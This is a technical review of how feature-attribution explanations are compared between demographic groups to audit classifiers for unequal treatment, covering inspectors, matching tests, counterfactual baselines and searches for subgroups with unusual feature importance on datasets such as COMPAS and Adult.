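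In the disease model from earlier, fever and cough interact. A cough gets 30 points of credit in a patient with a fever and 10 in a patient without one, while not having a cough gets −30 and −10. Suppose 75% of patients have a cough in each of two hospitals. In hospital A, 80% have a fever, compared with 20% in hospital B, whether or not they cough. With the same reference population as before, the average credit for a cough is 26 points in hospital A and 14 in hospital B. For no cough, it is −26 and −14. The mean attribution of cough is then 13 in hospital A and 7 in hospital B. This 6-point gap comes entirely from the credit part, since coughs are equally common in both hospitals. But the model has no information about the hospital, and comparing patients with the same fever status removes the difference.

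*ShapShift* (2026) describes a more direct method for such cases. It keeps the model fixed and attributes the change in average prediction between two populations to changes in subgroup probabilities, including conditional ones such as the share of coughing patients who have a fever.

Correlated features can produce a credit part even without an interaction, depending on which of two methods the analyst uses to fill in unknown features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the method interventional if it averages over the whole reference population, and conditional if it averages only over cases that share the known features.

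Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 to people with high incomes and 0 to everyone else. It also receives their sex but ignores it. There are as many men as women, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women have high incomes. The average score is 0.5, so a high earner's attributions must sum to 0.5.

| High earner | Interventional: income | Interventional: sex | Conditional: income | Conditional: sex |
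|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Woman | 0.50 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

Someone who knows only that a person is a man would expect a score of 0.8, so conditional SHAP credits part of his score to his sex. Income then receives almost twice as much credit for a woman as for a man with the same income, although the classifier treats them identically. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between conditional and interventional SHAP should depend on the application. Interventional values are safer for checking whether a classifier uses a feature differently between groups, because they give no credit to features that the classifier ignores.

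Credit can also differ for a third reason, which is that each group is given its own reference population. If the classifier with the score 2x is explained within each group, the value 9 earns 2 × (9 − 7) = 4 points in group A and 2 × (9 − 3) = 12 in group B. The value part is still +8, but the credit part is now −8, so the gap is zero. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, found the same error in functional ANOVA and accumulated local effects, two other methods of dividing a function among its features. Because both methods use the population's own data, they can show a difference in the rule between two populations when the rule is identical. For discrete data, Quintero and colleagues prove under mild conditions that only a decomposition that ignores the population's distribution always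 avoids this error. But ignoring the data altogether can mean evaluating a model on nonsensical inputs, so a realistic reference population shared by both groups is a workable compromise.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a related example with one linear model and two datasets. Each feature has the same distribution in both datasets, but the features are correlated in only one. The conditional SHAP values differ between the datasets even though the model is the same.

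### Whose credit to use as the standard

The formula above measures the value part with the average of the two groups' credits. Using only group A's credits or only group B's may change the sign of the result. If a feature raises scores in group A but lowers them in group B, having more of it looks like an advantage under A's credits and a disadvantage under B's.

In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) investigated how often this happens when splitting outcomes. They compared deaths among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one dataset and five kinds of model. At least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on tables of data. The reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level in 2 subsets with linear regression and 19 with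 TabPFN, so many of them could be noise, but a more flexible model clearly didn't solve the problem.

In the subset of patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. When the relationship between features and deaths was estimated from women's data, men's characteristics added 2.1 points to the gap. They reduced it by 0.7 points when the relationship was estimated from men's data, though this was not significantly different from zero. Averaging the two results gives +0.7 points and hides the disagreement. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both, which also makes sense for attributions.

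Wage studies also show why the part of a gap that feature values don't explain is a poor measure of discrimination. *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* uses records of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland and finds that the unexplained gap shrinks by up to 39% with different methods. Its size depends heavily on how flexible the model is and whether there are comparable men and women in the data.

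### Removing the protected attribute

If a classifier never receives a person's sex, there can be no attribution gap for sex, but sex may still affect the predictions indirectly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) defines proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes. A proxy can be a single feature, such as the name on a résumé, or a combination, such as someone's browsing history. Because of proxies, deleting the protected attribute, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, is ineffective.

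Begley and colleagues retrained a classifier on the Adult dataset so that its output no longer depended on sex, and the SHAP gap for sex fell to zero. But more than 98% of its predictions on the test data stayed the same, and the demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The gaps for marital status and relationship, which describes a person's role in the household, grew. An analyst who looked only at the gap for sex would have thought the disparity was gone. The sum of the gaps is harder to manipulate, because it always equals the difference in average predictions.

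Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should give credit to a protected attribute that the classifier doesn't use. Merrick and Taly consider such credit paradoxical. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the opposing view that it can expose an undesirable proxy. The classic case is redlining, in which lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods and so excluded people by race. Conditional SHAP values can give race credit in such a case, but as the income example shows, they can do so whenever race correlates with a feature that the classifier uses, even if that use is legitimate.

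Begley and colleagues also trained a correction that brings the original classifier closer to demographic parity. The corrected classifier's average predictions for men and women are nearly equal, but individual features still have gaps in opposite directions. The contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other features.

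## How can whole sets of explanations be compared between two groups?

Comparing whole sets of explanations takes into account how a feature's attributions vary within a group and how they combine with the attributions of other features. Averaging each feature's attributions discards this information. With ten features, each explanation is a point in ten-dimensional space, and an analyst can test whether the two groups' points come from the same distribution.

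*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which comparing attributions one feature at a time misses a difference between groups. The score is x₁ − x₂, and each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Group A contains everyone whose two features are equal, and group B contains everyone else. The attributions of x₁ have the same distribution in both groups, and so do those of x₂. But a person's two attributions always have opposite signs in group A and the same sign in group B, so everyone in group A scores 0 and everyone in group B scores 1 or −1.

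Three published methods compare whole explanations. One predicts the group from the explanation, another compares matched cases, and a third explains each case against two reference groups.

### Predicting the group from the explanation

Mougan and colleagues define equal treatment as statistical independence, which means that a person's SHAP values carry no information about the protected attribute. They test for this with a second classifier, the Equal Treatment Inspector:

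1. Split the data into three parts and train the model on the first.
2. Compute SHAP values for the second part and train the inspector to predict the protected attribute from them. The inspector's inputs leave out the protected attribute itself.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on the third part.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the inspector scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. If explanations are independent of the group, the AUC is 0.5 for any inspector. A significance test checks whether the measured AUC exceeds 0.5 by more than chance would produce.

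Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. An earlier version by David Lopez-Paz and Maxime Oquab used accuracy, which is misleading when the groups differ in size. If 90% of people belong to one group, a classifier that always guesses that group is right 90% of the time, but its AUC is only 0.5. In simulations with groups of equal size, Mougan and colleagues found that the AUC version was also better at detecting small differences.

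An AUC of 0.5 doesn't prove equal treatment, because the inspector may be too simple to detect a difference. Logistic regression adds up the attributions with fixed weights, so it can't separate the groups in the x₁ − x₂ example, where only the combination of signs matters. The choice of inspector also mattered when Mougan and colleagues applied seven kinds to a model built with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. The AUC ranged from 0.634 with a single decision tree to 0.821 with logistic regression.

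If explanations are independent of group membership, the classifier satisfies demographic parity, meaning its predictions have the same distribution in both groups. This is because SHAP values are additive, so a person's prediction depends only on their sum. If the SHAP values carry no information about the group, their sum can't either.

The reverse doesn't hold, since different attributions can have the same sum. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂ and the two groups are equally large. In group A, x₁ follows a bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and x₂ lies anywhere between −3 and −1. In group B, the two features swap roles. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so there is demographic parity. But if both groups together serve as the reference population, the sign of the first attribution is enough to identify a person's group about 99% of the time. (Mougan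 and colleagues, who constructed this example, subtract each group's own mean. That removes most of the difference, but the distributions still have different shapes.)

In another simulation, a model had three features, the third of which correlated with the protected attribute. When the outcome depended on all three, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. When it depended only on the first two, the AUC stayed near 0.5, because the model had learned not to use the third. An inspector trained on the raw features detected a difference in both situations. Comparing explanations therefore has the advantage of excluding differences in the data that the model doesn't use.

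Mougan and colleagues also compared pairs of racial groups on 2014 Folktables data from California, using XGBoost models and logistic regression inspectors. To measure demographic parity in the same way, they trained other inspectors on the model's predictions alone.

| Task | Groups | AUC from explanations | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
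| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Moving house | Asian and mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |
| Commuting time | White and mixed | 0.557 | 0.497 |

For comparison, randomly assigned groups gave an AUC of 0.501 on the income task. In several rows, the predictions barely distinguish the groups but the explanations do. This is partly expected, because a list of attributions contains more information than its sum. For example, if two groups tend to have different occupations, their attributions for occupation will differ even if the effect on the average prediction is small.

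The results depend little on the explanation method. LIME and SHAP gave similar AUCs on simulated data, but LIME was less stable. With linear models, interventional and conditional SHAP values gave AUCs that agreed to at least five decimal places. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* applies the same kind of test to two periods instead of two groups, to check whether new data has changed how a model makes its predictions.

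### Matching similar cases

The inspector compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, even if their circumstances differ. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares people with similar features. It studies procedural fairness, meaning fairness in how decisions are reached. For groups, this requires that similar cases from the two groups have similar decision logic. The paper's measure is GPF_FAE, short for group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations.

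The method draws 50 people at random from one group and pairs each with the most similar member of the other group, using the straight-line distance between their standardised features. It then repeats this in the opposite direction, which gives 100 pairs. Searching in both directions matters because the women matched to typical men, for example, may not be typical women.

Next, it compares the two sets of 100 explanations by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two explanations. The similarity is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Write k̄(A, B) for the average similarity between an explanation from set A and one from set B. Then

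$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(A,A) + \bar{k}(B,B) - 2\,\bar{k}(A,B)$$

The squared MMD is zero if explanations are, on average, as similar across the sets as within them. Suppose there is one feature, and two attributions a distance d apart have similarity e^(−d). Half of the attributions in set A are +0.4 and half are −0.4, while all those in set B are 0. The average similarity is 0.72 within A, 1 within B and 0.67 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.72 + 1 − 2 × 0.67 = 0.38. Comparing the signed means would not reveal this difference, because both are zero.

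An MMD has no natural threshold, so Wang and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle the group labels of the 200 explanations many times and recompute the MMD after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original one. GPF_FAE is this p-value, and they treat a model as procedurally unfair if it is 0.05 or less.

A high GPF_FAE is therefore good, but it doesn't measure how large a difference is. Two unrelated samples from the same distribution would give about 0.5 on average. Values near 1 are possible because matched partners resemble each other more than random people do, so shuffling usually makes the sets less alike. The value also depends on the number of pairs, since a larger sample can make a smaller difference significant. Wang and colleagues tried between 10 and 500 pairs and found that the test could miss unfair models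 when there were too few. They chose 100 to balance reliability against computing time.

They validated the measure, GPF_FAE, on one simulated dataset and eight real ones, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). For each dataset, they trained a neural network that should be fair, using only features with little correlation to the protected attribute, and another that should be unfair, in which the protected attribute clearly favoured one group. GPF_FAE was between 0.943 and 1.000 for the fair models on eight datasets, and at most 0.012 for all nine unfair models.

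These were extreme cases. Wang and colleagues resampled four datasets to make them less fair, and for COMPAS and LSAT, a dataset of law students, they changed the training objective to favour unequal outcomes. With ordinary training, the test found no significant difference on either dataset (values of 0.619 on COMPAS and 0.422 on LSAT), even though both models received race as a feature. Wang and colleagues conclude that using a sensitive feature doesn't by itself make a model procedurally unfair. But a non-significant result from 100 pairs can't rule out a small effect of race.

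German Credit was the exception among the fair models, with a GPF_FAE of only 0.525. Its test set had 200 people, too few to provide close matches. When Wang and colleagues looked for matches among all 1,000 people, the average distance between matched people fell from 2.77 to 2.33 and GPF_FAE rose to 0.708. They recommend choosing matches from at least 1,000 cases, or generating artificial matches if the data is too sparse.

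The choice of explanation method again had little effect on the results. For logistic regression models, SHAP and two gradient-based methods gave almost perfectly correlated results, but SHAP took 85 seconds on average and the others took about a quarter of a second. An analyst can also run the test on each feature separately to find the source of a difference. On the simulated data, this identified the protected attribute and its proxy in all ten runs.

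After matching, GPF_FAE compares the two sets and ignores who was paired with whom, a weakness that more data wouldn't fix. For the earlier classifier with the score 2xs, a high x raises the score in group A and lowers it in group B, so two partners with the same x have opposite attributions. But the attributions have the same distribution in both groups. The MMD is therefore close to zero, and the inspector would miss the reversal too. Comparing each person directly with their partner would reveal it.

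### Explaining one case against two groups

Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG) avoids matching by explaining the same person twice. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) computes integrated gradients for a person with the average man as the baseline, and again with the average woman. Both averages include only people with the same true outcome as that person, such as those who repaid their loans. The method rescales the two explanations to the same length, so that only the relative importance of the features counts, and measures the distance between them. A distance of zero means that the rescaled explanations are the same with either baseline.

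Popoola and Sheppard use this measure to train models as well as to audit them. Their training method, FairX, penalises a model for differences between the two explanations, for wrong predictions and for unequal error rates. They compared FairX with an ordinary neural network and five established fairness methods.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Best of the five fairness methods | FairX |
|---|---|---|---|
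| German Credit | 0.190 | 0.152 | 0.066 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 | 0.147 | 0.034 |
| Adult | 0.191 | 0.190 | 0.054 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.057 |

The numbers are average GCIG values, so lower is better. FairX's F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, differed from the ordinary network's by less than 0.01 on every dataset. However, FairX was the only method trained to reduce GCIG, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In a separate experiment on COMPAS, a network trained only to predict well had a GCIG of 0.030, and the full method lowered it to 0.023.

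### Testing the measures on one linear rule

A linear classifier with the same coefficients for both groups is a useful test case because its rule is clear, and the three measures give conflicting results for it.

| Linear classifier with shared coefficients | Inspector | GPF_FAE | GCIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups have the same distribution of features and outcomes | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
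| The groups differ in a feature that the classifier uses | Flagged | Not flagged if matches are close | Flagged |
| The groups differ only in the protected attribute, which the classifier uses | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

Suppose income raises everyone's score at the same rate, men have higher incomes on average, and the classifier doesn't receive sex. Each person's income attribution is a fixed multiple of their distance from the average income, so it carries the same information about sex as income does, and the inspector flags the classifier. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, only one of three features differs between the groups. The inspector's coefficients correctly identify this feature. Mougan and colleagues describe it as a source of unequal treatment, but the classifier applies the same coefficients to everyone.

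GPF_FAE does not flag the income rule if the matches are close, since people with the same features have the same explanation. It does respond when the protected attribute is an input. When Wang and colleagues gradually increased that attribute's coefficient in a logistic regression, GPF_FAE fell on every dataset. Such a classifier uses one formula for everyone, but the formula includes a bonus or penalty for group membership.

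The inspector can miss this kind of penalty because it leaves out the protected attribute's own SHAP value, which the definition of equal treatment covers. In a linear model, the penalty doesn't affect the other SHAP values, so they look the same in both groups if the other features do. Comparing average predictions would reveal the penalty.

For GCIG, write b^A and b^B for the two groups' average features. Before rescaling, the difference between a person's two attributions for feature i is

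$$w_i(x_i - b_i^A) - w_i(x_i - b_i^B) = w_i(b_i^B - b_i^A)$$

The person's own value, xᵢ, cancels out. This leaves the coefficient times the difference between the groups' averages, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A linear classifier can avoid a difference before rescaling only by ignoring every feature whose average differs between the groups among people with the same outcome. Training a model to reduce GCIG therefore discourages it from using such features, even if they are relevant to the decision.

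Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, themselves criticise using a separate baseline for each group. Separate baselines can make a model seem to treat two groups differently when it applies the same rule to both, as in the earlier example with the score 2x.

The same paper proposes a measure called counterfactual explanation consistency (CEC). CEC pairs each person with the most similar member of the other group who has the same true outcome, and explains both against the same baseline. It matches only on features that a lender may legitimately consider, such as income and debt. A linear classifier that uses only these features scores close to zero if the matches are good. Unlike GPF_FAE, CEC compares the two members of each pair directly, so it can also detect reversals.

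CEC runs from 0 for explanations that point in the same direction to 1 for opposite ones. An ordinary neural network scored 0.56 on German Credit and 0.48 on Adult, and training to reduce CEC lowered these scores to 0.21 and 0.08. A score of 0.56 corresponds to a large angle between the two explanations, about 68 degrees. Some of that difference may come from imperfect matches, which were also a problem for Wang and colleagues on German Credit. Scoring similar pairs from within one group would help to separate the effect of imperfect matching from that of group membership, which can't explain differences within a group.

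### Two meanings of equal treatment

The measures give different results for the income rule because they are based on different ideas of equal treatment. Mougan and colleagues hold that explanations should be independent of the group, while Wang and colleagues hold that similar people should face the same rule.

The main argument for independence is that a rule that is the same for everyone can still discriminate through proxies. Under redlining, comparing applicants from the same neighbourhood would not reveal the discrimination. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore argues that a model's logic should not depend on group membership, directly or indirectly. Ferrara, who helped develop the inspector, writes that an inspector with better-than-chance accuracy "proves that the model is treating groups differently". In the income example,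 this is true only if applying one rule to groups with different incomes counts as treating them differently.

In their paper on CEC, Popoola and Sheppard appeal to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. They object to a lender that judges men mainly by their credit scores and women mainly by their employment history, even if it approves both at the same rate. People who hold this principle would not object on the same grounds to a lender that gives income the same weight for everyone, even if the groups' average incomes differ.

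Mougan and colleagues give an example that supports this side of the argument better than their own. They describe blind review of scientific papers as a model of equal treatment, because reviewers judge a paper's quality without knowing which country it comes from. But if papers from one country were better on average, quality would raise their scores more often. The explanations would then depend on the country, and the inspector would flag blind review as unequal treatment.

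The survey by Popoola and Sheppard lists both ideas among its requirements for fair explanations: similar people from different groups should receive similar explanations, and the overall distribution of explanations shouldn't vary between groups. These requirements can conflict. For example, a linear rule that uses income meets the first but fails the second if incomes differ between the groups.

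Their general definition suggests a way to relate the two positions. It requires explanations to have the same distribution in both groups among people who share task-relevant features, which exclude the protected attribute and its proxies. If no feature counts as relevant, this becomes the independence that Mougan and colleagues require. If every feature the classifier uses counts as relevant, any classifier that doesn't receive the protected attribute passes, as long as all explanations use the same reference population.

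Much of the dispute is therefore about which features a decision may legitimately depend on, and that can't be settled by the explanations. In their CEC experiment on Adult, Popoola and Sheppard matched men and women on working hours, occupation, and capital gains and losses. They left out education and marital status because these might be proxies for sex. Someone who considers education a legitimate reason to predict a higher income would match on it too, and could reach a different conclusion about the same classifier.

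## How are groups found in which one feature matters unusually much?

The comparisons so far start from groups that the analyst has chosen, such as men and women. If the largest gap is in a less obvious group, checking one protected attribute at a time can miss it. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of younger men, younger women, older men and older women, and a feature has an average attribution of +0.2 for younger men and older women and −0.2 for the others. Men, women, younger people and older people then each have an average of zero, so the gaps appear only when the analyst combines sex with age.

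Checking every combination of attributes is infeasible when there are many. The Folktables data used by Chang and colleagues has 16 protected attributes. If each were a yes-or-no question, a group could be defined by a yes, a no or either answer to each, which gives 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations. Some of these are impossible, such as being both married and widowed. Numeric attributes such as age add many more, since a group can cover any range. Chang and colleagues therefore developed a method that searches for groups with large gaps without listing every group.

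### Feature importance disparity

Write F_j(g) for the importance of feature j in group g, and F_j(X) for its importance in the whole dataset. The feature importance disparity (FID) is the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{FID}(j,g) = \lvert F_j(g) - F_j(X)\rvert$$

A measure of importance is separable if it is a sum of individual attributions:

$$F_j(g) = \sum_x g(x)\,\phi_j(x)$$

Here g(x) is 1 if person x belongs to the group and 0 if not. The definition also allows fractions, so a biracial person could be half a member of each of two racial groups. Membership depends only on protected attributes. In the experiments with separable measures, each group consists of everyone for whom a weighted sum of these attributes exceeds a threshold. A group can therefore combine several attributes, including numeric ones such as age.

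Like LIME's overall scores, these sums grow with the size of the group. The average form, AVG-FID, corrects for this:

$$\text{AVG-FID}(j,g) = \left\lvert \frac{\sum_x g(x)\,\phi_j(x)}{\sum_x g(x)} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \phi_j(x)\right\rvert$$

This is the attribution gap between the group and everyone, measured with signed means.

Separability makes the search easier because each person adds a fixed amount to the total, whoever else is in the group. Chang and colleagues also tried a measure that isn't separable, a feature's coefficient in a linear regression fitted to the group's recorded outcomes. Adding one person can change every coefficient, so this version needs a different search, which may stop at a group that is better than similar groups but not the best overall.

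The regression version measures the data rather than the classifier. In the earlier example of bright students, the coefficient for studying finance is 0.9 among all students and 0 in the minority, but the average SHAP values for the rule that selects finance students show no such gap.

### The search as a game between two players

AVG-FID is hard to maximise directly because adding a member changes both the sum and the group size it is divided by. But among groups of nearly the same size, the one with the largest sum also has nearly the largest average. Chang and colleagues therefore search for the largest sum within a narrow range of sizes, repeat this for other ranges and compare the averages. Their experiments used five ranges, from 1–5% of the data up to 20–25%.

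To keep the group within its range, the algorithm sets up a game between two players. One chooses a group and the other sets a price per member. Each round has three steps:

1. The group player subtracts the price from everyone's attribution and chooses the group with the largest total.
2. The price player raises the price if the group is too large, or lowers it if the group is too small. A negative price is a subsidy for adding members.
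3. The algorithm averages the choices made so far and stops if neither player could gain much by changing strategy.

Suppose the four groups of younger and older men and women are again equally large, but the average attributions are now 0.30 for younger women, 0.10 for younger men, 0.05 for older women and −0.15 for older men. The target size is 20–25% of the population. With no penalty for each person included, the best choice is everyone except older men, or 75% of the population. Older women drop out once the penalty per person exceeds 0.05, and younger men drop out once it exceeds 0.10. That leaves younger women, who make up 25%. Their average is 0.30, compared with 0.075 for everyone, so the AVG-FID is 0.225. A second run with all signs reversed searches for groups with unusually low attributions.

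The group player's task, called cost-sensitive classification, is to find the permitted group with the lowest total cost. Including a person has a cost, here the price minus the attribution, and leaving them out has a cost of zero. Chang and colleagues prove that, given an oracle, a procedure that always solves this task, the algorithm gets as close as desired to the largest disparity in a number of rounds that grows with the square of the dataset's size. The result is an average over many groups, but in practice they choose, from the groups in individual rounds, the one with the largest disparity that has the right size.

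The experiments used an approximate oracle, which predicted each person's cost from their protected attributes by linear regression and included everyone with a negative predicted cost. If the regression has a constant term, changing the price only moves the cut-off, because the price is the same for everyone. The search therefore selects the people whose protected attributes predict the highest attributions. This works in the example with younger women, where the effects of sex and age add up. It would fail in the opening example, where neither sex nor age predicts the attribution on its own, so the regression would give everyone the same prediction.

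### Results on held-out data

A search through many groups will find some large gaps by chance (the multiple testing problem). Chang and colleagues therefore searched one part of each dataset and measured the disparities on another. They used COMPAS, the Folktables income task for Michigan, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and a dataset of 395 Portuguese school students. The disparities were similar in both parts for LIME, SHAP and gradients (how steeply the score changes with each feature), but less stable for regression coefficients.

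The table gives some of the largest disparities on the held-out data.

| Dataset | Method | Feature | Average for everyone | Average in the group | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | SHAP | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | 4%, about 50 people |
| COMPAS | Gradient | Arrest without charge | 0.09 | 0.02 | 5%, about 60 people |
| Students | SHAP | Absences | −0.15 | −2.1 | 2%, about 4 people |
| Bank | SHAP | Euribor interest rate | −0.004 | 0.016 | 3%, about 180 people |
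| Folktables | LIME | Age | −0.0007 | −0.11 | 21%, about 2,100 people |
| Folktables | SHAP | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3%, about 300 people |

The student result is based on about four people, so it is weak evidence even though it comes from held-out data. On the bank data, only a few features had large disparities, and Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern elsewhere, so an analyst would have few features to investigate. When logistic regression replaced the random forest on COMPAS, age and prior convictions still ranked highest, but the SHAP disparity for age fell from 0.40 to 0.21.

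In about half the cases, searching over combinations of protected attributes found larger disparities than searching over single attributes. On COMPAS, for example, the gradient for an arrest without charge in one combined group was about a quarter of its overall average, and no group based on a single attribute had a disparity nearly as large. In most of the other cases, the two searches gave similar results. The single-attribute search sometimes found slightly larger disparities because the algorithm for combinations stopped early.

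Group descriptions can be misleading. Chang and colleagues label each group by the protected attributes with the largest weights, and they label the COMPAS group with a high SHAP value for age "Asian-American". The version of COMPAS with 6,172 people includes only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants, according to Responsibly's *Demo*, a guide to a fairness software package. A group of 4% has about 247 people, so at most about one in eight could be Asian. In a separate check with LIME, the main weights for the group with the largest age disparity were for being young and not Asian, although the main results label such a group "Native-American". Both minorities are so small that no method of processing race in the papers reviewed by *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) kept either as a separate group.

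### Why "225 times more important" is misleading

Chang and colleagues write that age is on average "225 times more important" in one Folktables group than in the whole population. The rounded values in their results, −0.11 for the group and −0.0007 for the population, give a ratio of about 157. Both ratios are large mainly because the population average is close to zero. If that average were −0.0001, the ratio would be 1,100, but the gap would still be about 0.11.

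Age may matter a lot even when its average attribution is near zero, because it may raise many people's scores and lower many others', so that the attributions cancel. With SHAP, the average can be zero by construction if the population serves as its own reference. The mean absolute value would avoid this cancellation. It is also separable, so the same algorithm could search for groups in which a feature has large effects in either direction.

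The group was defined by marital status, which is related to age. Chang and colleagues warn that correlations between a feature and the attributes that define a group can account for part of a disparity. Suppose a linear classifier adds 0.01 to the score for each year of age, and the average age is 44 overall but 29 among people who have never married. The never-married group's mean SHAP value for age is then −0.15, although the classifier treats age identically for everyone. On COMPAS, age is both a feature and a protected attribute, so the search can find a large disparity just by selecting young people. Splitting the gap into its value and credit parts would help identify such cases.

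### The case of prior convictions

In their main case study, Chang and colleagues trained a random forest on COMPAS to predict reoffending. The number of prior convictions had a much higher average SHAP value in a group that made up about 9% of the training data, which they describe as largely defined by Native American and African American men. About half of all defendants are African American, so the group can include only some of the African American men. Age is the only other protected attribute that could separate those men from the rest.

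The classifier was about 1% less accurate for this group than for everyone, and its false positive rate, the share of people who didn't reoffend that it predicted would, was about 1% higher. Training a separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%. If these results come from the held-out fifth of the data, the group had about 110 people, so the gain in accuracy is about eight more correct predictions. Removing prior convictions from the original model moderately reduced the differences in fairness but noticeably reduced its performance.

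The separate model also more than halved the SHAP disparity for prior convictions. The choice of reference population could explain this drop. If SHAP used the group's own data as the reference, the new model's attributions would average close to zero whatever the model had learned.

Chang and colleagues suggest investigating whether police treat these men differently, which could distort the records of both prior convictions and reoffending. A separate model wouldn't correct such errors, because it would learn from the same records.

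### Comparison with fairness metrics

Chang and colleagues also checked whether groups with high disparities differ on standard fairness metrics. The table shows each group's result minus the result for everyone. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives, such as people who reoffended, that the classifier identifies. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed rates.

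| Dataset and method | Feature | Rate of positive predictions | True positive rate | False positive rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | Age | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.07 | +0.24 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | Age | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.40 | −0.12 |
| COMPAS, gradient | Arrest without charge | −0.24 | −0.35 | −0.12 | +0.37 |
| Bank, LIME | Number of employees | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.15 |
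| Bank, SHAP | Euribor rate | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Folktables, LIME | Age | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.07 | +0.19 |
| Folktables, SHAP | Education | +0.17 | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.09 |

The differences are substantial, but for SHAP they partly result from how the attributions are calculated. A group's signed means add up to the difference in average predictions, so selecting a group for a high average attribution tends to select people with high predictions, unless other features offset it. On COMPAS, the gap for age is 0.40 and the rate of positive predictions is 0.37 higher. A classifier that makes more positive predictions for a group will usually also have higher true and false positive rates for that group, and the three rates move together in every row. Comparing the group with others that have equally unusual average predictions would remove this effect, but comparing it with random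 groups of the same size would not.

The reverse search found smaller disparities. Chang and colleagues used an existing program to find the groups with the most unequal false positive rates, then looked for the feature with the largest disparity in each. On COMPAS, the largest SHAP disparity was 0.06, compared with 0.40 when they searched for disparities directly. On Folktables, it was 0.05, compared with 0.13. The two searches therefore don't find all the same groups.

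### Tests on simulated data

To check for false discoveries, Chang and colleagues simulated 4,000 people whose outcome was the sum of three features and some noise, regardless of age, sex or race. The largest disparity was 0.13, which is small compared with the outcome's standard deviation of about 7. They then multiplied the effect of one feature, x₂, by 50 for older Hispanic people, who made up about 13% of the population.

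The search now found disparities of 27.13 for being Hispanic, 10.6 for age and 1.78 for x₂, while the next largest was 0.03. The group with the largest disparity included 64% of the older Hispanic people. The method detected that something was different about them, but x₂, the feature whose effect had changed, ranked only third.

The signed mean helps to explain this. The average of x₂ was 100, so multiplying its effect by 50 greatly raised the outcomes of everyone in the group, and being older and Hispanic became a strong predictor. But x₂ had the same distribution inside and outside the group, so its large positive and negative attributions mostly cancelled, even though the model relied on it much more for people in the group. The test also used only one dataset of each kind, so it doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

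### Searching outcomes instead of attributions

Two newer methods search recorded outcomes for unusual groups and don't need attributions. They can detect differences in the data that a classifier has not learned, but they can't show which features it relies on.

Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, introduce DIFFSUB, which starts from two populations, such as men and women, and looks for a region of the data where their outcomes differ most. In the example of bright students, it could select those who study finance, since all of them are bright in the majority and none are in the minority. For each candidate region s, DIFFSUB computes

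$$G_\gamma(s)\,E(s) - \lambda\,C(s)$$

E measures how far apart the two populations' outcomes are within the region. G is higher for regions that include a large share of both populations. It is the geometric mean of the two shares, raised to a power γ that the analyst chooses. With γ = 1, a region containing 20% of men and 5% of women has G = √(0.20 × 0.05) = 0.10. C is a penalty, weighted by λ, for regions in which other features still predict the outcome. For example, if the men in a region are older than the women and age affects the outcome, the difference in outcomes may come from age.

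DIFFSUB describes each region by a rule, such as a range of ages and a range of cholesterol levels. It starts with soft boundaries so that it can improve the rule in small steps, then gradually sharpens the boundaries. On data from COVID-19 patients at two New York hospitals, it found that men died substantially more often than women among non-Black patients who had diabetes but no cerebrovascular disease or hypertension. A standard search for groups with unusual death rates instead found younger patients without certain serious conditions, among whom men and women died at similar rates.

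The outcome can also be a classifier's errors. Xu and Vreeken compared two classifiers on the Adult dataset. They found a group, people with medium to high capital gains and no doctorate, for which logistic regression was wrong 20% of the time and a model built from many decision trees only 3%. This shows where logistic regression is unreliable, but not which features cause its errors.

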